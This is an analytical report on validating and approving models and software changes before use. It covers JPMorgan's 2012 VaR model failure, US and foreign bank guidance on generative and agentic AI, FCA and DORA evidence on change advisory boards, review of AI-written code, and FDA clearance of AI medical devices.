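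Under the old model, the office would have started February well over its limit, and someone would have had to order it to cut its positions or approve another exception. The new model removed the need for that decision, and the traders kept going until 23 March, when the head of the office, Ina Drew, stopped them.

As a rough estimate, if losses had been proportional to the portfolio's size, a portfolio that stayed at $51 billion would have lost about $2 billion instead of $6.2 billion. The remaining $4.2 billion would be associated with the portfolio's growth in the first quarter. The new model's share of that amount could be smaller, because some of the growth came in January, before the model took effect, or larger, because large positions are disproportionately expensive to sell.

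We cannot attribute even the $4.2 billion to the model alone, because the office might have ignored a correct VaR figure too. The office exceeded all of its risk limits at some point during the quarter, and its managers disregarded several other warnings. The OCC, the office's main regulator, received notices of the breaches as they happened and apparently did not use them. Anyone who thinks the old model would have stopped the traders has to explain why VaR would have worked when the other limits and warnings did not.

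News of the VaR breach had already reached the chief executive, and the office cared enough about it to press for a new model. Drew's order also shows that a limit could work, since it came a day after the office exceeded a different limit, on how much the portfolio would lose if credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) widened by 10%. Keeping the old VaR model might therefore have forced a decision about seven weeks earlier. It seems fair to say that the trading strategy caused the loss and the new model added to it.

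The bank's explanation also moved in this direction. In May, Dimon emphasised the inadequate model, but by July, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) put poor judgement, execution and escalation in the investment office first.

### Failures before and after approval

Three of the failures occurred at the release gate. The review was hurried, the reviewers came under pressure from people who wanted a particular number, and they approved the model with a known defect still unfixed. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to compare the two models and test the spreadsheet. The haste is still hard to excuse, because the bank already had a working model and a delay would only have denied the office permission to hold positions that were already over the limit.

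In the earlier example of a lender whose old scorecard fails in a recession, delay means continuing to use a model that the bank knows is too optimistic, but JPMorgan's old model was at worst too cautious. The reviewers could have let the office start using the new model while still enforcing the old limit on the old model's figures until the automation was finished. This would have given the traders a good reason to get it finished. Instead, they received the full benefit of approval on the first day and faced no consequences when the work was not done.

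The unmet condition was also partly a monitoring failure. Someone should have been assigned to check that the office met it, with the authority to suspend the model if it had not. An approval that expired after, say, 30 days would have ended on 29 February, more than three weeks before Drew stopped the trading.

Monitoring could also have exposed the low VaR without anyone opening the spreadsheet. About 40 trading days passed between the model's approval and Drew's order. If the 95% VaR had been correct, losses should have exceeded it on about two of those days. If the reported VaR was half the correct figure and daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would have exceeded it on about eight, which would have been hard to explain as bad luck.

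But this test needs honest figures for daily profits and losses, and the traders weren't supplying them. Instead of valuing their positions at the midpoint between buying and selling prices, as many firms do, they used whichever side of the range made their losses look smaller. By 20 March, they had reported losses of about $275 million for the year, while the gap between reported and actual results was $600 million to $800 million, according to internal emails. The loss for 10 April was first estimated at $5.7 million and later at $395 million, six times the new model's January VaR. The office's valuation controllers had reviewed the traders' prices and raised no objection. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

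The people whose risk the model measured had pushed for its approval, and they also supplied the figures that would have tested it in use. Longer back-testing before approval would have been harder to manipulate, because the portfolio had generally made money until the end of 2011 and the traders had less reason to hide anything until then.

The bank could restore the old model immediately but could not undo the trades. In one index alone, the office held a net position of $82.2 billion, or 10 to 15 days of trading by the entire market. Other investors knew roughly what the bank had to sell and traded against it. The bank first put the portfolio's first-quarter loss at $719 million, which the $660 million correction raised to about $1.4 billion. More than three-quarters of the final loss therefore came after Drew had ordered the traders to stop. Regulators then fined the bank about $1 billion.

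The board's remedies addressed both stages. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), directors asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and on how managers responded to breached limits. They also wanted risk managers to have more independence and standing, and internal auditors to have more expertise in risk. If a report in February had told directors that the new model's automation was unfinished and that the model had eased pressure on a risk limit, they would have had an obvious reason to question it.

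## Generative AI in banks and the rules outside the United States

The value-at-risk model that misled JPMorgan was a set of formulas, so a reviewer with enough time could have checked it line by line. Banks now also use generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. Some have begun to use agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment or changing a customer's record. SR 26-2, the American guidance of April 2026, covers neither generative nor agentic AI.

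The exclusion is in a footnote, where the OCC and the other two agencies describe both kinds of AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for anything outside the guidance. A bank therefore still has to govern its chatbot, but without guidance on how to do it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took the same position in a speech on 1 May. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that she also wanted to assess whether supervisory guidance is "fit for the future".

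The guidance covers a machine-learning model that scores a loan application but not a language model that reads the same application and recommends a decision. This is odd because the language model is harder to understand and the applicant has just as much to lose.

### The promised request for information

When the agencies replaced the old guidance, the OCC (2026) said in a news release that they would issue a request for information "in the near future". Agencies use such requests to get public comment before they write guidance or rules. This one would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. CRA, a consultancy, still described the request as planned in its 9 July briefing, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies appear not to have issued it by early December. Its questions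 are not yet public, so it is unclear whether any will concern validation before use.

People can easily confuse it with the consultation already under way on proposed guidance for banks' relationships with outside companies, which is open for comment until 16 December (Newsroom America, 2026). The guidance matters for generative AI, which banks mostly buy from outside developers, but it covers suppliers of every kind.

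Examiners haven't waited for either text and by June were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The agency used AI to help write the framework and, following a recent executive order, calls AI "super intelligence" in it. The framework ranks systems by what they can do rather than how sophisticated they are, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

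Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists steps that a bank "may" take, though the OCC states that it does not expect banks to take any of them. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document the system's purpose, the data it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. It may also assess how serious and how reversible a mistake would be. Another optional step is approval at "meaningful lifecycle gates".

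Banks will probably use the framework to prepare for examinations anyway. An examiner who asks to see test results puts some pressure on a bank to have them, even if no guidance requires the tests.

### Why validation before use fits these systems badly

A credit scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. If an assistant answers a question about overdraft fees correctly 95% of the time, a validator who asks it ten times has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no mistake. The validator would need to ask 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Software can do this, so randomness makes validation more work but still possible.

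Open-ended use is a harder problem. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below r, a validator needs about

3 / r

tests without a single error. For a serious mistake in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, that means about 3,000 clean tests. The calculation works only if the tests resemble the conversations that people will have with the system. A scorecard has one purpose and a fixed list of inputs, but employees can ask a general assistant to summarise a complaint, translate a contract or judge whether a customer looks like a fraudster. Three thousand good answers about overdraft fees would tell the bank almost nothing about contracts, and validators can't test uses that nobody has thought of yet.

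Vendors also change their models after the bank has approved them. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for tools like these, partly for this reason. If a vendor updates its model every eight weeks and a validation takes 12 weeks, the American average for a bank's riskiest models, the vendor will have replaced the version being validated before the validators finish their report.

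A bank can reduce this problem by asking the vendor to keep it on a fixed version until the vendor retires that version. It can also rerun a standard set of test questions after every update. This may take only hours, but it finds only the failures that someone thought to test for.

An agent's small errors accumulate. If an agent takes 20 steps to complete a task and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only about 82% of its tasks without a mistake. Agents can also pass mistakes to each other. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. In a real bank, the share would depend on how the bank connected its agents and where it made them stop for approval. Validators therefore have to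 test the whole system, since an agent that works well alone may still do damage in a chain.

### What banks do now

Many banks avoided these difficulties by deciding that the system was not a model. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks classified Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into office software, as a productivity tool. SR 11-7 required validation only for models, so these banks could give Copilot to staff quickly. But at least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such assistants by default.

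Banks have also moved AI out of their ordinary model inventories. In the ProSight survey, 59% of respondents said their institutions record AI systems separately, up from 14% in 2025. The share that gives a separate AI committee or working group responsibility for policy rose from 4% to 28%. ProSight ran the survey before April, so the exclusion in SR 26-2 cannot have caused the change. The sample size is unknown and different banks may have answered each year, so the size of the increase is uncertain. That there was an increase is more credible, because Risk.net's 44-bank study, *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), also found banks building governance for generative AI alongside their model risk process.

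At many banks, a separate AI inventory seems to have weaker rules than the ordinary model inventory. When respondents to the ProSight survey class an AI system as a model, 87% validate it at least sometimes. But 42% never validate the systems in a separate AI inventory, and 60% never validate those they class as tools. Classification therefore often determines whether a system faces a release gate at all, which gives a business unit in a hurry a good reason to argue that its new system is a tool.

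Monitoring does not make up for the missing validation. In the same survey, 44% of respondents said they do not monitor or test individual AI uses, and another 31% do so only ad hoc. These figures may overstate the problem, because only 29% had any AI use that had reached continuous, governed operation, and some of the others may have had little to monitor. Only 11% of respondents were using agents so far.

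Employee review of outputs was the most common control on generative AI in banks, at 71%, compared with 22% for checking whether answers are reasonable, 10% for measuring how often the system makes things up, and 6% for testing bias or fairness. Yet *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that few banks formally evaluate whether the reviewers catch mistakes.

A bank could test its reviewers with little effort by adding 50 summaries with known errors to the normal queue and counting how many the staff notice. If they notice 30, they miss 40%. At that rate, if an assistant writes 1,000 summaries a week and 2% contain errors, eight faulty summaries would get through each week, despite a policy that a person checks every summary.

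The Risk.net study also found that a third of banks, about 15 of the 44, keep no logs for generative AI models. This is probably the most worrying result in either survey. If a bank discovers that its assistant has been giving customers wrong information about fees, it can switch the assistant off, but without logs it can't find the customers who received the wrong answers. Few of the banks that keep logs review users' prompts systematically.

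Most banks in the study have an AI governance committee, though ownership is fragmented. This is compatible with ProSight's 28%, since a bank can have a committee without making it responsible for the policy. Banks are also automating their tests, sometimes using one language model to grade another's answers, but few let the grader approve a system without human approval. This is sensible because the grader may have the same weaknesses as the model it grades.

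European banks are not clearly further ahead. In McKinsey's survey, 18% had developed validation standards for generative AI, 25% had a dedicated validation team, and 4% had built dedicated tools. The published article does not give the sample size, but its generative AI percentages are all consistent with a sample of 28 banks, in which case the 4% would be one bank.

### Validate first, or approve the use and watch it

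*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* describes a March 2026 paper in which Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argues for formal validation. Sharma wants banks to classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them before deployment. This would reveal invented answers and opaque reasoning while the bank can still decide what to do about them. Sharma also recommends human review and a library of approved prompts. The March paper draws on tests, but Sharma kept their results confidential, so readers can't tell how many flaws the validation caught.

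The head of AI at a large global bank took the opposite view, telling Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a general model that developers adapt to many uses. On this view, a bank should approve particular uses and monitor the results. McKinsey recommends a version of this approach because the same model may draft emails in one department and advise customers in another. It suggests basing the depth of review on the use and combining continuous monitoring with periodic validation.

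The two positions are closer than the quotations suggest. Sharma accepts that nobody can validate a foundation model in the traditional sense, and McKinsey still wants independent validation and approval. Before a bank lets staff use a model to summarise complaints, it needs to know how well the model does that task, which a validator can test. It doesn't need to know how well the model performs at everything. The bank still has to decide which uses need an independent reviewer's approval, and whether that reviewer can stop the launch.

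A long gate is hard to justify for a general office assistant. Suppose an assistant saves each of 5,000 employees an hour a week, and each hour is worth $60. A 12-week validation then costs the bank $3.6 million in lost time. With a one-in-ten chance of a serious flaw and a gate that catches 60% of flaws, as in the report's first worked example, the potential harm would have to exceed $60 million to justify the gate. If the gate catches only 20% because use is open-ended, the harm would have to exceed $180 million.

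But a shorter review of the most dangerous feature could still be worthwhile. A two-week check of which files the assistant can open would cost $600,000. If a serious access flaw is just as likely, and the check catches 60% of such flaws, it is worth the cost when a flaw would cause more than $10 million in harm. A leak of client records could plausibly cost that much, and the bank could not reverse it.

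Waiting can also be dangerous. The American Banker piece gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. Attackers probably have similar tools and will not wait for a bank to validate its own, which is a good argument for early use under interim limits. A tool that can search the bank's own code and report problems, but not change anything, does little harm when it is wrong. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that advises customers on mortgages, because the bank already has staff who can do that.

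The bank will bear most of the cost if a vendor's AI system causes harm. Vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to the other American Banker article. If a bank pays $2 million a year for an assistant that causes $50 million of harm, it can recover at most 4% from the vendor. The vendor has little financial reason to test the system for the bank's uses, so the bank has to do it.

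Approval by use with monitoring is therefore the better general approach, with full validation before launch for uses that decide what happens to a customer or move money. This approach depends on monitoring. A bank without logs cannot argue that it will catch problems after launch, so it should apply a stricter gate before release until it has them.

### What must be finished before use in other countries

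Most banks in *Model Risk Benchmarking* expect supervisors to ease their scrutiny of model risk in the United States and tighten it in Europe. The written rules differ in the same direction. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI because it is new, and none of the four foreign regimes in the table excludes it for that reason.

| | Applies from | Generative AI | What must be finished before use |
|---|---|---|---|
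| United States, SR 26-2 | April 2026 | Excluded | Nothing specific; the bank chooses its own controls |
| United Kingdom, SS1/23 | 17 May 2024 | Covered if it meets a broad definition of a model | Independent validation and approval, with temporary exceptions |
| Canada, E-23 | 1 May 2027 | Covered | Review and approval, in proportion to the model's risk |
| Singapore, draft AI guidelines | 12 months after the final version | Covered | Review before deployment, in proportion to materiality |
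| European Union, AI Act | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Covered when used to score people's credit | Conformity assessment, registration and, for the lender, an impact assessment |

SS1/23 is a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, mostly the larger ones. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a system that produces text instead of numbers is not automatically excluded. A British bank would find it harder than an American one to classify every AI assistant as a tool rather than a model. A bank that uses a model before validation must treat this as a temporary exception and report it to senior management. Banks must also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management as a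 whole.

Canada's banking supervisor explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model in the revised Guideline E-23. The guideline will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, whereas the 2017 version applied only to deposit-takers. High-risk models will need a more thorough and more independent review than low-risk ones, but both will need review before deployment. This is close to the old American approach under SR 11-7, extended to the systems that the United States now excludes.

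In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft guidelines specifically for AI, including generative AI and agents, and took comments until the end of January 2026. With the proposed 12-month transition, no institution would have to comply before 2027. Under the draft, a bank would judge each system's materiality by its impact, its complexity, and how much the bank relies on it. The bank would then set its testing, pre-deployment review and monitoring according to that materiality. The guidelines would apply to an AI system even if the bank regarded it as a tool rather than a model.

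The EU's AI Act is a law, not supervisory guidance, and it classifies systems mainly by use. An AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, unless it is used to detect financial fraud, while a language model that drafts emails does not. The language model that reads loan applications, which falls outside the American guidance, would therefore face some of the strictest requirements in Europe.

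The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Before release, the provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, check its training data, test its accuracy, build in logging and human oversight, and write technical documentation. It then checks the system against these requirements in a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies, and registers it in an EU database. Before first using the system, the lender must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

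This gate is less strict than it sounds, because for credit scoring the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. A bank that builds its own scoring system would be assessing its own work, and the Act does not require the separation between developer and validator that banks know from model risk management. The pressure to comply comes from penalties, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

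The Act also links the release gate to review during use. As part of the documentation required before release, the provider must have a plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analyzing data on how the system performs after release. Providers must generally report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days. A bank would need to keep logs to meet these duties.

The Act partly addresses vendor updates. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a change that the provider planned for in the original assessment does not count as substantial. For example, a provider could specify in advance that it will retrain a scoring model every quarter and list the accuracy and fairness tests each new version must pass. This exemption suits routine retraining better than a switch to a different language model, whose behaviour the provider could not have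 described in the original assessment.

The EU's requirements for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender with a new scoring system therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and then to avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it more accurate.

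## One million technology changes at UK financial firms

A rule that makes every redesign burdensome encourages firms to save up their changes and release them together. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that batching changes this way is a mistake. Banks and insurers constantly change their payment systems, apps and databases, and many use a release gate, in which a committee must approve the riskier changes first. Firms log what happens after each change goes through the gate.

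The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) examines more than a million technology changes that such firms made in 2019. Financial firms reported nearly 1,000 material incidents to the FCA that year, and 17% of those incidents came from technology changes.

### How the FCA compared firms

The FCA asked 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers) for 18 figures each, including how many changes of each type they made, how many changes caused incidents, and how many of those incidents affected customers. Four more firms gave it complete logs of their changes and incidents. The FCA also sent questionnaires, including a confidential one for board members, and held workshops.

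It defines changes and incidents broadly. A change is any addition, modification or removal that could affect an IT service, so a security patch and a new banking app can each count as one. An incident is an unplanned interruption to a service, a loss of service quality, or the failure of a component that has not yet affected any service.

The FCA scored each firm on how many incidents it had per change, how severe they were, whether customers noticed, and how long they lasted. It then grouped the firms by hierarchical cluster analysis. In the usual version of this method, each firm starts in its own group, and the software repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only a few remain. The analysts then looked for practices that the best-performing firms had in common. This is a good way to find ideas worth testing, but 23 firms are too few to separate the effects of practices that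 tend to occur together.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The FCA gives two incident totals, 13,767 in its findings and nearly 20,000 in its description of methods, perhaps because they cover different sets of firms. Of the 13,767 incidents, 14% affected customers, or about 80 per firm. Failed changes tended to do more damage than other failures, causing 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of those that firms rated as high severity.

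Major changes led to 2,600 incidents, or 19% of the lower total, so even a committee that caught every bad major change would not have prevented the other roughly 80%.

### What change advisory boards do

A change advisory board is a committee that helps to assess, prioritise, authorise and schedule changes. Typically, a developer submits a ticket that describes the change, the test results and the plan for reversing it. Members, who may come from operations, security and the business, ask questions and look for clashes with other work, then approve, postpone or reject the change. Firms usually require this approval for major changes, meaning those they consider high-risk or high-impact.

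The boards in the FCA's sample approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many boards work more like "flight control" than a quality check. This coordination is still useful, because two teams that update connected systems on the same night can break both.

The volume of work may explain the approval rate. The 23 firms made an average of about 3,000 major changes each, or 57 a week. A board that reviewed all of them in a two-hour weekly meeting would have about two minutes for each, enough to spot a scheduling clash but not a faulty line of code.

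### Smaller releases and older governance

Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better on the FCA's score. Most firms changed their core systems every one to three months. Among firms that changed them at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated the process, and 89% made some use of microservices, small pieces of software that a team can replace separately. These firms also tended to have less old technology, and old technology was associated with more failures. The data therefore cannot show how much of their success came from releasing often.

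Some of the advantage of small releases may be arithmetic. If ten changes each have a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, independently of one another, a release that contains all ten has a 15% chance. Splitting it into ten releases lowers the failure rate per release to 1.6% without preventing any faults. But small releases also have a real benefit, because engineers know where to look when something breaks and can withdraw one change while keeping the other nine. The FCA's score also included the severity and duration of incidents, which would not improve just because the same changes were counted as more releases.

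However, firms that described more of their work as DevOps, in which developers and operations staff work as one team and often release faster, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA drew no firm conclusion from this because the sample was small. The results in favour of frequent releases come from the same sample, so they warrant the same caution.

Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year also had proportionally fewer incidents. This may be because people get better at a process with practice. But firms often rewrite their governance after a bad failure, so new arrangements could be a result of incidents rather than a cause.

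### DORA's surveys

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research programme that has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), it began at the software company Puppet Labs, became an independent research group, and has belonged to Google since 2018. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of this work and more than 31,000 respondents.

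DORA surveys people about their team's practices and results, then uses cluster analysis to sort the teams into low, medium, high and elite performers. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, elite teams release many times a day and fewer than 15% of their changes fail, while low performers take months to release a change and 46% to 60% of their changes fail. These rates are far above the FCA's 1.6%, partly because DORA counts releases, which can contain many changes. If each change had a 1.6% chance of failing, a release of 50 changes would fail 55% of the time.

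DORA (2019) compared heavyweight and lightweight approval processes. In the heavyweight kind, an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, had to approve significant changes. Respondents whose organisations required this were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that heavyweight approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that more approvals slow the process, which leads teams to release larger batches less often, and that more of those releases then fail. The lightweight kind was a process that everyone understood, and respondents who had a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

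The figure of 2.6 is less serious than it sounds, because DORA's performance groups depend partly on speed. Waiting for a committee takes time, so boards would push teams towards the bottom group even if the boards had no effect on quality. The finding on failures is more informative, but DORA's account of its earlier research is confusing. It says its 2014 research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated" with failure rates, which would mean fewer failures, but then cites the same research as finding no such benefit.

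Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, also associated effective change management with automation and less manual approval. Both companies sell tools that automate software delivery, and Google sells the cloud services that much of this software runs on, so none of the three is neutral.

### Do the boards prevent failures?

The changes that boards reviewed failed more than twice as often as the average, but firms send changes to a board because they are risky, so the higher rate doesn't show that the boards achieve little. The FCA's workshop participants blamed the failures on the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into parts. Nobody measured what the failure rate would have been without a board, and it might have been 3.8% or 8%.

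The approval rate does not settle the question either, because the FCA's averages fit both a board that prevents most incidents and one that prevents few. Suppose a board approves 90 of 100 major changes, and 3.8% of those, or about 3.4, cause incidents. If all ten rejected changes would have caused incidents, the board has prevented about three-quarters of the incidents. If the rejected changes were no riskier than the rest, it has prevented about 0.4 incidents and blocked nearly ten harmless changes.

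A board can also prevent failures without rejecting anything. Developers who expect hard questions may test more carefully or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting, and the board may approve a change only after asking for a better rollback plan. A firm could check for these effects by counting the changes that developers altered, postponed or withdrew because of the board, much as the OCC suggested judging a bank's validators by the changes they had brought about. The deterrence argument is less convincing for boards that rejected nothing all year, because developers eventually notice that the board never rejects a change.

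Emergency changes come closest to a natural test of pre-release review, because firms rush them through it. They failed slightly less often than other changes, but many are small repairs, and if one causes a new problem, staff may record it under the incident that is already open.

DORA's result has a different weakness because it comes from a survey at one point in time. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If organisations with high failure rates add boards, and the boards bring those rates down to the average, the survey will show no difference between organisations with boards and those without, just as it would if the boards did nothing.

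Detailed logs would allow a better test. Many firms score each change for risk and send those above a cut-off to the board. Changes just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally risky, so if those just above it fail less often than those just below, the board is probably helping. The complete logs that four firms gave the FCA might have been enough for this test.

Until someone does, the evidence is reason to doubt that having a committee approve each change is worth the delay. In the earlier cost formula, that approval means a longer wait with no clear gain in the share of flaws caught. The evidence doesn't justify removing all independent review, and DORA doesn't recommend that. DORA's current guidance calls for a colleague to review every change, with support from automated tests, and for high-risk changes to get extra scrutiny. The board would coordinate teams and decide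 the larger trade-offs between speed and risk.

### Review when AI writes the code

Developers now struggle to keep up with reviewing their colleagues' code because AI writes code faster than people can read it. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which someone else reviews before the change joins the shared code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. By their main estimate, AI raised output by about half.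 Output per developer doubled, but part of that increase occurred across all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

Review changed even more than output:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
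| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

These are trends across the whole company, not estimates of AI's effect. The percentages also don't reflect the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed roughly 211 of them, up from 89, and commented on 65, up from 39, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

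The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure doesn't capture defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain. Even if the failure rate stays constant, more changes mean more failures. The average firm in the FCA's sample made 35,000 changes a year, which at a 1.6% failure rate is 560 incidents. Tripling the number of changes at the same rate would bring that to 1,680. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, although DORA recommends keeping changes small.

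The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new code repositories, so other firms may see smaller changes. The evidence from open-source projects is milder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor. Among people who operate fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These developers therefore already got less review than others before such tools were in use.

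Reviewers use AI too. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. The interviews suggest that people turned to AI review because their workload was rising, which fits what happened at the company with the 802 developers.

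Elsewhere, the volume of changes has become too large for human review. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 in September. The chart in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) suggests that the September figure was a peak, reached on the 9th. Reading 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 625 people a full working day. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the music service more than doubled its monthly changes with AI and adapted its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response.

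This is sensible if the checks after release work, but there is some reason to worry that they don't always. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people and found that AI use was associated with faster delivery but also with more instability, meaning failed releases and unplanned repairs. The effects were small and based on people's reports about their own workplaces. A year earlier, DORA had found that AI use was associated with both slower delivery and more instability, so teams seem to have solved the speed problem first.

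DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code, and warns that testing and change approval must grow with the volume of code. The report is a framework for estimating costs and benefits, not a new survey, and DORA calls the results a "high-uncertainty estimate" (InfoQ, 2026).

Better figures may take a while. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced around the start of September that it would not run a survey in 2026. In the 2025 survey, 61% of developers had never used an AI agent, according to *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), an interview with Riggins, a technology journalist. DORA's last large survey therefore mostly describes teams that worked without the tools now producing much of the code.

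### From ordinary software to AI systems

If a payment app crashes, customers complain within minutes and engineers restore the old version. A credit model that underestimates risk or treats one group of applicants unfairly causes no crash. DORA's measure of failure counts only releases that need immediate intervention, so the release of such a model would count as successful.

AI changes are also harder to make small. An engineer can often update one part of an app without changing the rest, but retraining a language model can alter its answers to every question, and so can adding a single sentence to its standing instructions. The number of lines changed is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A developer can still limit how many people a change affects by releasing it in stages. The FCA describes one form of staged release, canary deployment, which might start by sending 10% of traffic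 to the new version.

Banks spend weeks validating their models, while a change advisory board looks only briefly at a ticket, so DORA's finding does not count against model validation. Review by colleagues cannot replace validation either, because a teammate knows the code well but wants the same launch. Neither the FCA nor DORA tested a gate whose reviewers were both expert and independent.

The advice not to treat all changes alike is easier to apply to AI, and it is consistent with the banks' practice of scaling review to materiality. A committee could leave prompt edits to automated tests and review by a colleague, and focus on new uses, new access to data, and new powers to act.

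The FCA's findings on suppliers also apply to AI. Outside companies did more than 30% of the development work at the firms in its sample, yet most firms did not track changes that suppliers made to their own products, and suppliers often did not announce them. Of the incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, 18% came from third parties, and changes caused 22% of those. A bank that rents a language model is in the same position, and it can review updates only if its contract requires the supplier to give notice of them.

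## AI in US medicine, with clearance before sale and monitoring in use

An American hospital that buys AI software depends on its supplier much as a bank does, but a government agency has often reviewed the product first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device. Most AI devices need the agency's authorisation before they can be sold. An outsider therefore controls release, unlike with banks' validators and change advisory boards.

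### Clearance by comparison

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices fall into the middle class and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and tested performance to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes two other routes. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, which needs no predicate. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

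Suppose a company wants to sell software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans and moves suspicious cases to the top of the radiologist's list. It picks as its predicate an earlier product with the same purpose. It runs its software on several hundred stored scans that experts have already read, and shows that it finds bleeds about as often as the predicate does, with about as many false alarms. The company doesn't have to show that doctors treat patients sooner or that fewer patients die, and it generally doesn't have to test the software on new patients as they arrive.

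Few makers test their devices more than the FDA requires. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Three had studies of patient outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

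Lunde also warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. If a product finds 95% of bleeds and each successor finds two percentage points fewer than the one before, the fifth successor would find 85%. Each comparison could still look acceptable, because a small test could easily miss a two-point difference.

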